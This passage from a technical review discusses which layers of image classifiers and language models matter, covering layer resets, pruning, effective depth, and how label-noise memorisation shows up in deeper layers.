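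No layer was ambient in all fifty networks. Changing one convolution in the third stage had an average effect of 36% across the networks, but 95% in a network trained on images blended with complex patterns. The first convolution and the final classifier were critical in every network. Three networks first trained on unlabelled images had many ambient layers in the last three stages and relied slightly more on their early layers. Modern training recipes, which give better accuracy than the original ResNet recipe, also shifted reliance towards the early blocks.

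Adversarial training is the closest of these comparisons to a change in task difficulty. It trains the network to correctly classify images that an attacker has slightly altered to cause mistakes. The stronger the attack, the more critical the layers were on average, which agrees with the earlier finding that harder tasks involve more layers. Most of the increase was in the first two stages, while the last and deepest stage became, if anything, less critical.

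Across the fifty networks, those with higher average criticality did not tend to be more accurate. The rank correlation was −0.46, and only −0.17 without the adversarially trained networks. All these figures need caution because Gavrikov and colleagues replaced each layer's weights with new random ones instead of restoring its initial weights. In the 2019 MNIST network, new random weights ruined performance even in layers that tolerated a return to their initial weights, so a high criticality score need not mean that a layer learnt a lot.

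In fine-tuned networks, the layers that prove critical when reset can lie in quite different places. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) took networks fine-tuned on medical images and reset one layer at a time to its weights at the start of fine-tuning. In vision transformers, which apply a transformer to patches of an image, the critical layers were often where layers copied from an earlier network met layers with fresh random weights. In convolutional networks, the critical layers were the final ones and some others spaced throughout the network.

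Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, deleted layers instead of resetting them. Vision transformers withstood the loss of almost any single layer. As more layers were removed, accuracy fell gradually, and more slowly in larger models. The later layers had very similar representations but were still important for classification. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Layers Created Equal: A Neural Collapse Perspective*, report that the middle layers of deeper models contribute very little. They also found that adding depth reduced memorisation in transformers but increased it in convolutional networks, so results for ResNets may not apply to language models.

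### Removing layers from language models

Developers of large language models rarely publish the random starting weights, so researchers who want to know which layers matter usually delete them, a procedure called pruning. Skip connections make this possible. If *x*ₖ is the representation that enters block *k*, and *f*ₖ is what the block computes, then

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

The final representation is the original input plus everything the blocks added. Deleting a block removes its contribution and slightly changes the input to all later blocks. Deleting an early block should do more harm, because more blocks depend on it.

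Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* to choose which blocks to delete. They measured the angle between the representations entering and leaving each group of consecutive blocks, and removed the group with the smallest angle. They then repaired the model by fine-tuning it on 164 or 328 million tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights and 32 to 80 layers.

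The deeper layers changed the representation least, apart from the last one, which changed it a great deal. On MMLU, the scores stayed nearly flat as layers disappeared and then dropped abruptly to guessing. The drop came when 45% to 55% of the layers were gone in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Other tests gave very different results:

| Test | Task for the model | Effect of removing layers from Llama-2-70B |
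|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose one of four answers to a knowledge question | Little change until 40–50% of the layers are gone, then guessing |
| MMLU with written reasoning | The same, after writing out the steps | Fairly flat at first, as without the steps |
| BoolQ | Answer yes or no to a question about a passage | Similar to MMLU |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most sensible of four continuations | Falls as soon as any layers are removed |
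| GSM8K | Solve a school mathematics problem | Falls as soon as any layers are removed |
| C4 | Predict the next token of web text | Loss rises slowly and steadily, after the repair |

Gromov and colleagues conclude that the early layers are probably critical for storing knowledge, while the deeper layers matter for more complex computation such as mathematical reasoning. They also considered whether deleting deeper layers might harm any task that requires a long written answer. The result for MMLU with written reasoning is evidence against this, although the intact model scored only about 43% in that format, compared with 69% when it answered directly.

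*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that removing even one layer can sharply lower scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, while the quality of news summaries stays largely stable. The layers responsible for the drops differed between the Qwen and Mistral models and between tasks, so reasoning had no fixed location in the network.

The parts of a block also differ in importance. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that removing attention layers hurt their vision transformers more than removing the same number of fully connected layers. In language models, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026) finds that a large proportion of the attention layers is redundant.

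### How language models use their depth

Deleting a layer shows whether a model can do without it. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined what the layers do in the intact model, mainly using the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K problems. They first measured the size of each block's addition relative to the representation it was added to. This ratio stayed fairly constant in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers.

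The design of most current language models would by itself lead us to expect a gradual decline in each layer's relative contribution. Each part of a block receives an input rescaled to a standard size, so at the start of training all parts make additions of about the same length. If these are independent and have length 1, the sum of *n* of them has a length of about √*n*. After 4 additions the next one is half as long as the sum, and after 100 it is a tenth as long. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), by Sun, Song and colleagues, attributes the weakness of deeper layers to this rescaling. According to the summary of the argument in *Void in Language Models* (2025), the variance of the representation can grow exponentially with depth, until a deep block does little more than pass on its input. But the drop in the middle of Llama is abrupt, which suggests that the two halves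 of the trained network also do different jobs.

To find out what those jobs are, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time. A language model computes a representation at every position in a text, uses it to predict the next token, and can use it again at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half harmed the prediction at the same position about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. But it hardly changed predictions at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The later layers also depended little on one another.

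Csordás and colleagues then used the logit lens, which converts intermediate representations directly into predictions. From about the middle of the network onwards, these early predictions became much more like the final one. The team concludes that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, and that the second half refines the prediction of the current token.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether language models rely more on deeper layers for harder problems. They calculated the average position of the influential layers for mathematics problems at several levels of difficulty, and for questions that require one or more facts in sequence, such as the birthplace of a book's author. With 20 examples at each level, they found no shift towards deeper layers as the problems got harder. This could be due to how language models are trained rather than a limit of their design.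 When they trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics alone, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. Fine-tuning a Llama model on the same kind of problem mostly did not have this effect. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also found that, in GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned to reason about relations, the use of more layers for harder problems depended on the training method.

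Larger models seem to spread similar computations over more layers. Csordás and colleagues used a linear formula to predict the representations in Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those in the 28-layer 1.5B model. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through both models.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to four sizes of Qwen 2.5. They estimated the depth at which a model switches from building its prediction to refining it in two ways. One estimate is the depth at which blocks switch from mainly cancelling parts of the representation to strengthening what is already there. The other is the depth at which the logit lens's five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

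| Model | Layers | Change to strengthening, HellaSwag | Change to strengthening, AIME 2024 | Token overlap, HellaSwag | Token overlap, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 61% | 61% | 86% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 61% | 61% | 89% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 58% | 65% | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 69% | 73% | 97% | 95% |

The percentages show where the transition occurs as a share of all layers. AIME is a difficult mathematics contest for school students, while HellaSwag only requires common sense. Neither difficulty nor size changed the shares much, so the number of layers before the transition grew roughly in proportion to the total, from 17 of 28 to 44 of 64 on HellaSwag. Versions of the same models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use a greater share of their layers either. Their better results may come from working through more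 text rather than doing more with each token.

These shares are rough. One measure places the transition at around 60% of the depth and the other at around 90%, and Hu and colleagues describe their measures as somewhat unstable. For instance, the first measure gave 43% for the 7B model on GSM8K but 61% on the other two tests. On both measures, though, making a language model larger does not reduce the share of layers it uses before the transition. In the image classifiers of 2019, widening a network reduced the number of critical layers. The two findings are compatible because one comes from resetting layers in networks of fixed depth and the other from models that grew in width and depth together.

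*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds that models trained on protein sequences also do most of their useful computation in a subset of layers, while the rest mainly refine the result. *DepthBench* (2026), which compares different forms of skip connection, finds the first few layers important in almost every design. Their effect was large enough that it could hide differences in later layers, so the benchmark calculates its summary measure from the last three quarters of each network.

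Layers that only make small refinements are still useful. Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models generally performed better among 132 open models, even after controlling for other aspects of size. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) estimates that the part of the loss due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers. Doubling the depth would then halve that part, even though most layers make similar, small changes.

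### Can a removable layer still store something?

If a model can lose a layer without scoring lower, the model does not need that layer for that score. The layer may still store something the model learned.

Skip connections limit the effect of deleting any single layer. Without them, the layers after a deleted one would receive a kind of representation they never received in training. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2025), by Sun, Pickett and colleagues, suggests that skip connections lead the middle layers of a transformer to share one kind of representation, which would explain why they tolerate skipping and even reordering on some types of problem. Yet a small addition to the representation can matter. Suppose a representation has length 100 and a block adds a piece of length 2 at right angles to it. The direction changes by about one degree, so the method of Gromov and colleagues would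 rate the block as a good candidate for deletion. But the piece would still decide the answer if it favoured one of two surnames that were otherwise almost equally likely.

The model may also hold the same content in more than one layer. Deleting only one of the copies then does not reduce performance, just as some networks still work after any single layer is reset but fail when several are reset together. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) accounts for this dependence by estimating the value of a layer in combination with others. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing the layers it selected preserved more of the model's performance than using methods that ignore such interactions.

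Multiple-choice tests can miss what a model has lost. Suppose pruning lowers the probability a model gives the correct answer from 0.70 to 0.10, while a vague phrase gets 0.20. The model no longer produces the answer, and the loss on it rises from 0.36 to 2.30. But the model still picks the answer from a list if the three wrong options each have a probability of 0.02 or less. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds that after pruning, models could answer many questions only from a list of options, though they had previously answered them without one too. This may partly explain why MMLU scores stayed flat in Gromov and colleagues' experiments while the loss on web text rose. It does not explain everything, because scores on HellaSwag, which is also a multiple-choice test, fell immediately.

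A low score after deletion can be just as misleading. Gromov and colleagues also tried simply removing the deepest layers except the last. Llama-2-70B's score on MMLU fell almost to chance, but after the brief fine-tuning the model did almost as well as with the more careful choice of layers. They argue that the fine-tuning repaired the connection between the remaining layers and did not teach the model new facts. If so, most of the knowledge was already in the remaining layers, and the model had only lost the ability to use it.

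An improvement after deleting a layer does not prove that the layer held memorised content. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) describes recent findings that the last layers of language models can shift predictions towards generic words that later training favoured, so reading out an intermediate layer sometimes gives better answers. Such layers can make answers worse without storing particular training examples.

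Nearly all these experiments test networks on new data, which is their most serious limitation for the question of memorisation. Zhang and colleagues scored their resets on test images, and Gromov and colleagues measured the loss on text held back from the fine-tuning. A layer that stored only the wrong labels of particular training images would look ambient in such a test, and resetting it might even lower the error. A layer that stored a few rare facts would also be easy to miss. If only one question in 200 needed it, deleting it would lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point. To find memorised content, an experimenter has to reset layers and then test the network on the examples it had to memorise. Wang and Yang did this with networks they had trained on deliberately wrong labels.

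## What happens to each layer when network size and label noise vary together?

Wang and Yang trained a grid of networks varying in width and label noise, then re-initialised each layer of every network, one at a time. Because they had introduced the wrong labels themselves, they could measure how each reset affected both the training images and new ones. Their 2022 study is one of the most direct arguments that deeper layers hold what does not generalise.

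### The networks and the training data

Every network had five fully connected layers with ReLU activations and no skip connections. Wang and Yang avoided convolutions because these build in assumptions about images, which might have complicated the comparison between layers. They varied the size of the hidden layers and trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contain relatively few labelling errors. They added noise by shuffling a chosen fraction of the training labels, some of which stayed correct by chance.

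Each network trained for 10,000 epochs, with three runs on MNIST and six on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran and colleagues had found that test error can fall, rise and fall again as a single large network trains, as well as when network size increases. Wang and Yang argue that these two effects have different causes, so they trained for long enough to compare only networks that had converged. They chose widths and noise levels to suit MNIST, where the grid ran from networks too small to fit their labels to networks with more capacity than they needed. CIFAR-10 is harder, so more of the networks were too small to fit its labels.

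### Effective model complexity and the two hypotheses

Whether a network is "too small" depends on its width, the data and the training. Nakkiran and colleagues combined these in a quantity called effective model complexity, which is the largest number of training examples on which a training procedure achieves, on average, a training error of at most ε. They used 0.1 for ε as a rule of thumb. The procedure includes the network's design and the training time, so training for longer raises the effective complexity. They expected test error to peak where effective complexity is about equal to the size of the training set. Well below or well above that point, they expected any increase in effective complexity to lower the test error.

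Wang and Yang kept the number of images fixed and varied the noise, so they replaced the number of examples with the complexity of the data, measured as entropy:

*C* = *H*(images) + *H*(labels | images)

The first term grows with the number of images. The second is the uncertainty that remains about the labels once the images are known. Effective model complexity is then the largest *C* for which the average training loss is at most ε after a fixed number of epochs.

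Within one data set the images stay the same, so only the second term changes. If each image fully determines its true label, this term is zero without noise. With ten equally common classes, shuffling 10% of the labels adds about 0.72 bits per label, and shuffling half of them adds 2.42 bits. Shuffling half the labels of MNIST's 60,000 training images therefore adds about 145,000 bits in total. By Nikolaou's proof, every model that fits all these labels must store that much label noise.

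The study tested two hypotheses:

- **Monotonic contribution.** In fully connected networks without skip connections, early layers contribute even when the data are simple, and deeper layers start to contribute only when the data are more complex.
- **Final-layer distance.** The final layer's distance from initialisation provides an estimate of the effective model complexity.

### Results across the grid

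The contributions to training loss support the first hypothesis. In wide networks with little label noise, the deeper layers contributed very little, much as Zhang and colleagues found on clean MNIST. As the noise increased, the deeper layers gradually contributed more. A layer that is ambient when a network learns clean labels can therefore become important when the same network has to fit wrong ones. The comparison is between fully trained networks, so the deeper layers "start to contribute" as noise increases, not as training proceeds.

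The role of the deeper layers is less clear, because the training loss is an average over correctly and wrongly labelled images. A deeper layer may have been producing the wrong labels, or it may have been keeping the correct predictions intact while earlier layers changed to fit the noise. Separate losses for the two groups of images would help distinguish these possibilities.

Distance from initialisation followed a different pattern. For each noise level, Wang and Yang marked the width at which a layer had moved furthest. The marks formed a diagonal across the grid, because the maximum occurred in wider networks when there was more noise. Each layer had its own diagonal, which tended to lie further towards large widths and low noise in deeper layers. The layers moved less in networks beyond the diagonal.

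Like the recovered-label loss, the gap between training and test loss peaked along a diagonal, which Wang and Yang identify as the interpolation threshold.

| Measure | Networks too small to fit the labels | Networks near the threshold | Much larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from initialisation | Rises with width | Highest | Falls with width |
| Gap between training and test loss | Smaller | Highest | Smaller again |
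| Recovered-label loss | Lower | Highest | Somewhat below the peak |

Small networks can't fit all the wrong labels, so they mostly follow the general pattern, which also predicts the true labels of the mislabelled images. Much larger networks fit the wrong labels while disrupting this pattern less than networks near the threshold do, as in double descent generally. But their recovered-label loss is only a little lower, because they still give the wrong answer on the mislabelled training images.

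Recovered-label loss is weak evidence for Wang and Yang's claim that these larger networks are generally capable of "recognizing" the correct labels. Suppose two networks both give a wrong label a probability of 0.99. One gives the true label a probability of 0.009, for a recovered-label loss of 4.7. The other divides the remaining 0.01 equally among the nine other classes, for a loss of 6.8. Both networks answer wrongly, and the lower loss only means that the true label is a clearer second choice. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found that large networks confidently predict the wrong label for inputs similar to a mislabelled image, as well as for the image itself.

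Wang and Yang consider recovered-label loss more robust than test loss because it needs no separate test set and settles when the training loss does, whereas test loss can keep changing long afterwards. But with cross-entropy, the training loss may not settle either, because it can keep falling as a network becomes more certain of labels it already fits. Greater certainty about a wrong label raises the recovered-label loss.

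### What distance in the final layers measures

Wang and Yang plotted each layer's distance against the generalisation gap. Small and large networks followed two separate curves in the early layers, but the curves increasingly merged towards the output. In the deeper layers, greater distance was associated with a larger gap and higher recovered-label loss. They conclude that the distance of the final layers can be used to detect overfitting and estimate effective model complexity.

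The evidence for the link with overfitting is stronger. By definition, each combination of network and training procedure has a single effective complexity, whatever labels the network trains on, but the distance a layer moved changed with the label noise. Beyond the threshold, layers also moved less in wider networks, even though those networks can fit more complex data. The distance therefore seems to reflect how difficult it is for a network to fit its particular data, and this difficulty is greatest near the threshold.

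Label noise may also account for part of the correlation. More noise makes networks both move further and generalise worse, so distance and the generalisation gap would rise together across the grid even if distance gave no information beyond the noise level. A developer who wants to detect overfitting usually has one data set with an unknown amount of noise. The relevant test would be whether distance predicts the gap among networks trained on that data set.

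Comparisons between widths have a further problem, because Wang and Yang used the plain distance without correcting for the number of weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that a square hidden layer has moved by 4, 6 and 5 in networks of width 25, 50 and 100:

| Width | Plain distance | Root-mean-square change per weight | Change relative to typical starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 0.16 | 80% |
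| 50 | 6 | 0.12 | 85% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 50% |

The last column assumes starting weights with a typical size of one over the square root of the width. The plain distance peaks clearly at width 50, but the relative change peaks only slightly and the change per weight has no peak. The growing number of weights could therefore explain part of the rise before the diagonal, but not the fall after it, which would be steeper if divided by the number of weights. The peak also moved with the noise level, whereas an artefact of width alone would keep it at the same width. The diagonal therefore probably reflects a real effect, but its exact position depends on the measure.

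Others had already used this distance for whole networks. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, argued that stochastic gradient descent implicitly limits how far a network moves, which restricts its effective capacity. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes measurements on networks with four hidden layers and different widths, also on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with different training-set sizes and shares of corrupted labels. Wang and Yang extended this approach by measuring each layer separately. Their claim about the final layers is in some tension with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that a layer's distance did not consistently match how much the network depends on it.

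Increasing width can raise or lower other measures of the weights, depending on the noise level. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022), the spectral norm, which reflects how strongly weight matrices can stretch their inputs, fell with width when the labels were clean but rose with width under 40% label noise. A link between weight measures and overfitting found at one noise level may therefore not hold at another.

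### Do negative contributions mean stored noise?

The argument about memorisation rests mainly on the contributions to test loss and recovered-label loss. Early layers tended to contribute positively, while the overall contribution of deeper layers was usually negative. From this, Wang and Yang reason as follows:

1. Training the deeper layers lowered the training loss, at least with noisy labels, but raised the loss on new images and on the true labels of mislabelled ones.
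2. The deeper layers must therefore have captured the noise that remained after the early layers had learnt the widely applicable patterns.
3. Resetting the last few layers should make the network forget this noise and so reverse its overfitting.

The first step describes the measurements. The second step needs more evidence than a lower loss, because a reset can lower the loss just by making an overconfident network less confident.

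Neural networks often become overconfident. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test loss rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by giving its answers higher probabilities. This can raise the loss on new images, where some of its answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues also found that calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and accuracy, got worse as networks became deeper or wider.

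The effect also occurs with label noise. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained five kinds of convolutional network to tell cats from dogs. The training set also included 1,228 pictures of cars, a fifth of the total, randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". After the networks had fitted all the random labels, their error on new cats and dogs stayed nearly constant for the rest of training, which lasted up to 2,000 epochs. The training loss kept falling because the networks assigned higher probabilities to the labels they already predicted. Wang and Yang trained their networks for 10,000 epochs, easily long enough for the same thing to happen.

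Resetting a layer can reduce some of the network's overconfidence. In a ReLU network without bias terms, halving the weights of any one layer halves all the output scores, which makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the order of the classes. If training has increased the weights of a deeper layer, resetting them to their starting values may have a similar effect. Resetting an early layer may also shrink the scores, but it destroys features that the rest of the network needs, so the loss rises. Overconfidence alone could therefore produce positive contributions from early layers and negative ones from deeper layers.

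It could also explain part of the link between distance and the generalisation gap. A final layer that has moved far may have larger weights and produce more extreme scores. These scores raise the test loss and therefore the gap, which Wang and Yang define as a difference in loss.

Measuring recovered-label loss does not avoid the problem. Suppose a network gives a mislabelled dog a 0.99 probability of being a truck and 0.005 of being a dog, and a reset changes these to 0.80 and 0.10. The recovered-label loss drops from 5.3 to 2.3, but the network still predicts "truck".

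*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can separate the two explanations. The method divides the test loss into calibration error, which a suitable adjustment of the probabilities can remove, and refinement error, which remains afterwards and reflects how well the network distinguishes the classes. It estimates the two parts using temperature scaling, which multiplies all the output scores by a single number chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. This is equivalent to rescaling the last layer and never changes which class scores highest. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the two errors were lowest at different points in training.

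A hypothetical example with two classes shows how much miscalibration can affect a layer's measured contribution. An intact network gives every answer a probability of 0.99 but is right on only 85% of new images, so its test loss is 0.70. With one layer reset, the network is right on 80% and gives every answer a probability of 0.80, for a loss of 0.50. The layer's contribution, the reset loss minus the intact loss, is therefore −0.20, even though resetting the layer increased the number of errors. Multiplying the intact network's scores by 0.38 lowers its stated probability to 0.85, which matches its accuracy, and reduces its loss to 0.42. The reset network is already calibrated, so its loss stays at 0.50 and the layer's contribution becomes +0.08.

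Wang and Yang report the effects of their resets as losses, not as accuracies, so their results can't rule out overconfidence. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Measurement after a deeper layer is reset | If the network forgot wrong labels | If the network only became less confident |
|---|---|---|
| Test loss | Falls | Falls |
| Test error | Should fall | Stays the same |
| Answers on mislabelled training images | Change from the wrong labels to the true ones | Remain the wrong labels |
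| Contribution to test loss, with both networks calibrated | Remains negative | Close to zero |

Both effects may also occur together. If the reset damages useful features as well, test error could rise in either case, so the network's answers on mislabelled training images are the most informative of these measurements.

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) rewound layers to earlier points in training in three network designs. Rewinding the final layers had little effect on how often the networks gave the wrong labels they had memorised. This counts against the idea that resetting the last layers removes memorised content, although the networks and the method differed from those of Wang and Yang. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the idea some support, reporting that intermediate representations tend to resist overfitting even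 in networks that have memorised labels. If so, deeper layers may sometimes override useful information from earlier ones, and a well-chosen change to the deeper layers could recover it.

### Resetting the last layers as a cure for overfitting

Wang and Yang propose re-initialising the last few layers of a trained network as a form of regularisation. This would take almost no compute, since it needs no further training, only a saved copy of the starting weights.

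Their measurements do not directly test the proposal to reset several neighbouring layers together, because they measured each layer's contribution by resetting that layer alone. Zhang and colleagues' joint resets showed that a network that tolerates resetting each of several layers alone may not tolerate resetting them together, and that resetting a run of neighbouring layers is especially risky.

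Someone using the method would therefore need held-out data with reliable labels to decide how many layers to reset. The same data would allow temperature scaling, which corrects overconfidence without reducing accuracy. Resetting would be worthwhile only if it also reduced the number of errors.

Some networks can memorise random labels without much harm to their predictions on new images. In another experiment with randomly labelled cars, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová used 7,000 images and varied network size from about one to about 100 weights per image. As small or shallow networks fitted the random labels, their error on cats and dogs eventually rose. In the larger and deeper convolutional networks, this rise essentially disappeared, and test error was lowest after the networks had fitted every random label. Erasing the memorised labels from such a network would therefore bring little benefit,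 even if a reset could do it.

Resets during training have worked better. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) tested methods that partly reset a network and then train it again. With 20% or 40% of the labels randomised, these methods improved accuracy on CIFAR and on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The largest gain was more than 15 percentage points, on Tiny ImageNet with 40% noise. It came from combining Shrink & Perturb, which shrinks the weights and adds random noise to them, with distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs. When training already included standard regularisation, resets helped substantially with noisy labels but not with clean ones.

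A layer-wise method that resets deeper layers more often did better than Shrink & Perturb in some of these tests. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* suggests this may be because deeper layers learn difficult examples, such as mislabelled ones, later in training. This fits Wang and Yang's account, but the network trains again after each reset, and the gain may come from what it learns when it retrains. The result therefore doesn't show that a reset alone would remove the memorised wrong labels and leave the rest intact.

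### Open questions and later work

Wang and Yang did not know why the distance peaks along a different diagonal for each layer, since layers that train together might be expected to peak at the same width. They suggest that each layer learns a partly independent representation from the output of the layers before it.

They also could not explain why trained early layers work well with the initial weights of deeper ones, or why early layers can move far from their starting point while deeper ones seem to do better by staying close. They interpret the starting weights as a prior in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a network's test error partly by how far training has moved it from a distribution chosen before seeing the data. On this view, a deeper layer is penalised for moving away from its prior, but the theory does not explain why the penalty should matter more in deeper layers. Another suggestion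 is that a large network's many redundant weights, together with their starting values, make learning easier.

The third open question is whether convolutional and recurrent networks behave the same way. In ResNets, for example, the critical layers are spread through the network, so the last few layers may not be the right ones to examine. Wang and Yang cite supporting results from Stephenson and colleagues, who rewound layers of a VGG-16 network in 2021.

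No replication of the full grid seems to have appeared by late 2026. In the closest later study, Umar and colleagues (2025) varied width and label noise together on the same two data sets, but compared representations instead of resetting layers. They used the information imbalance, which measures how near each image's nearest neighbour in one representation is to that image in another. It is close to 0 if the neighbours stay close and about 1 if the two representations are unrelated.

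In very wide networks, training with moderate label noise left the last hidden representation almost equivalent to the one learnt from clean labels. But even when two wide networks were trained on the same noisy labels, their ten output scores did not fully predict each other, and the mismatch grew with the noise. In a convolutional network with four hidden layers, the last hidden layer was still largely insensitive to noise, and information was lost only between that layer and the scores. With entirely random labels, however, the hidden layer of a fully connected network changed, and a new classifier trained on its representations did worse than one trained on those of a layer with random weights.

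These results match Wang and Yang's conclusion that moderate noise has its clearest effect near the output, at least in wide networks. But the fully connected network had only one hidden layer, and the convolutional one was a plain design. Umar and colleagues also computed the imbalance on test images, so they found where noise disrupts how the network processes new images, which need not be where it stores the wrong labels of its training images.

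## At what depth do memorised labels become visible inside a network?

A network that has memorised the label "truck" for a photograph of a cat outputs "truck", but its early layers may still represent the photograph much as they represent other photographs of cats. To find the layer where this changes, researchers check in each layer whether the representations of mislabelled images are closer to those of images from their true class or to those of images with the same training label.

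### Class manifolds

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) used a method from statistical physics to make this comparison in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. A layer with *N* units turns each image into *N* activations, which are the coordinates of a point in *N*-dimensional space. The points for one class form a cloud called the class manifold. The method measures how easily flat boundaries can separate these clouds.

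Imagine splitting 100 classes at random into two groups and looking for one flat boundary with each group entirely on its own side. This gets easier as the number of dimensions grows. The manifold capacity is

capacity = number of classes / number of dimensions at which about half of such random splits succeed

With 100 classes, a layer with a capacity of 0.10 needs 1,000 dimensions to separate them, and a layer with a capacity of 0.04 needs 2,500. The theoretical minimum is 0.04 because Stephenson and colleagues used 50 images per class, or 5,000 in total. By a classical theorem, *N* dimensions are enough to split about 2*N* unrelated points half of the time, so 5,000 unrelated points need 2,500 dimensions. A layer at the minimum therefore does not group images by label.

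Three properties of the clouds determine the capacity, which rises as any of them gets smaller. The radius is the size of a cloud where it meets the boundary, the dimension is the number of directions in which the cloud spreads there, and the centre correlation measures how similar the directions of different clouds' centres are.

Stephenson and colleagues then measured these properties for four sets of images:

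| Set | Label during training | Label for grouping the images in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Unpermuted | True | True |
| Permuted | Random | The same random label |
| Restored | Random | True |
| Test | Not in the training data | True |

The permuted and restored sets contain the same photographs. A layer will have a high capacity for the restored set if it groups the photographs by what they show, and for the permuted set if it groups them by their memorised labels.

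### An abrupt change near the output

The main experiment used VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels permuted. Training ran for up to 1,000 epochs, without weight decay.

Early in training, when test accuracy was at its highest, the network had not yet learnt the random labels. Capacity for the permuted set stayed near the minimum in every layer. The restored set looked just like the test set, and the classes in both became easier to separate with depth. The network gave many of the mislabelled photographs their true labels, although it had trained only on wrong labels for them.

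By the end of training, the network had fitted nearly all the labels, but the geometry of its early and middle layers had hardly changed. They still grouped mislabelled photographs by true class. From the second-last of the 13 convolutional layers onward, capacity for the permuted set rose sharply, while its radius and dimension fell. In the same layers, capacity for the restored set dropped below its earlier level, which means they had mixed up classes that the layers before them had separated.

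Stephenson and colleagues found a similar pattern at other noise levels and in other convolutional networks. In ResNet-18, the permuted set became separable only in the last two layers they analysed, both on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, where the network memorised only some of the random labels. In AlexNet, the change was weaker and covered the last three layers. In a fully connected network with five hidden layers, trained on artificial data, the permuted set started to become separable after the second layer. This network is the closest in design to Wang and Yang's, so the change may be less abrupt in their networks than in VGG-16.

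The effect of label noise also grows with depth in other measurements. Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST and used linear formulas to predict simple properties of each digit, such as its area, from each layer's activations. The first layer gave the best predictions, whatever the share of random labels. Label noise made the predictions from deeper layers worse, and this effect increased with depth.

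Zhou and colleagues measured how compact the classes are in ResNets and in Swin transformers, a kind of vision transformer. For two classes with variances σ₁² and σ₂² around their means μ₁ and μ₂, their measure is

(σ₁² + σ₂²) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

The measure falls when the classes contract or move apart. With true labels, deeper layers reduced it faster than early ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that deeper layers contribute most to generalisation and are also the most prone to memorisation. The same ability to group images that share a label can help fit both true and random labels.

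However, early layers may also memorise to some extent. *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization* (2023) measures how much simple projections of a representation reveal about the true labels. It finds that all layers begin to memorise under label noise, and that earlier layers settle sooner.

### Rewinding the last convolutional layer

If the last layers do the regrouping, undoing their later training should restore the network's earlier accuracy. Stephenson and colleagues took a VGG-16 network trained for 1,000 epochs and rewound one layer at a time to its weights from various earlier epochs. Rewinding only the last convolutional layer recovered more than 90% of the best test accuracy achieved with early stopping.

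The three fully connected layers after the rewound layer kept their final weights from training on the random labels. They contain more than half of the network's weights, while the rewound layer contains about 7%. Rewinding that one layer still mostly returned the network's answers to their quality before memorisation. So the three later layers could not produce the memorised behaviour on their own, though they may still have held part of what it required.

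Rewinding an early layer brought no such recovery. Test accuracy approached its final value as the rewind epoch got later. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* reverses this result, describing it as if rewinding the early layers had restored accuracy.

In AlexNet, rewinding the last layer restored a large part of the lost accuracy. In ResNet-18, rewinding either of the last two layers had an effect, and the final layer did best when rewound to epoch 0, its starting weights. Wang and Yang propose this kind of reset, and here it improved the network's answers. Lower confidence alone can't explain that improvement, though it could explain Wang and Yang's losses.

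The rewinding test's 90% figure depends on rewinding to a favourable epoch, which a developer would need clean held-out data to find. Better accuracy on new images also does not prove that the network forgot the random labels of its training images. Wei and colleagues compare the result with a later study that located memorisation in small groups of neurons across many layers, mostly not the final ones.

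### Manifold dimension and double descent

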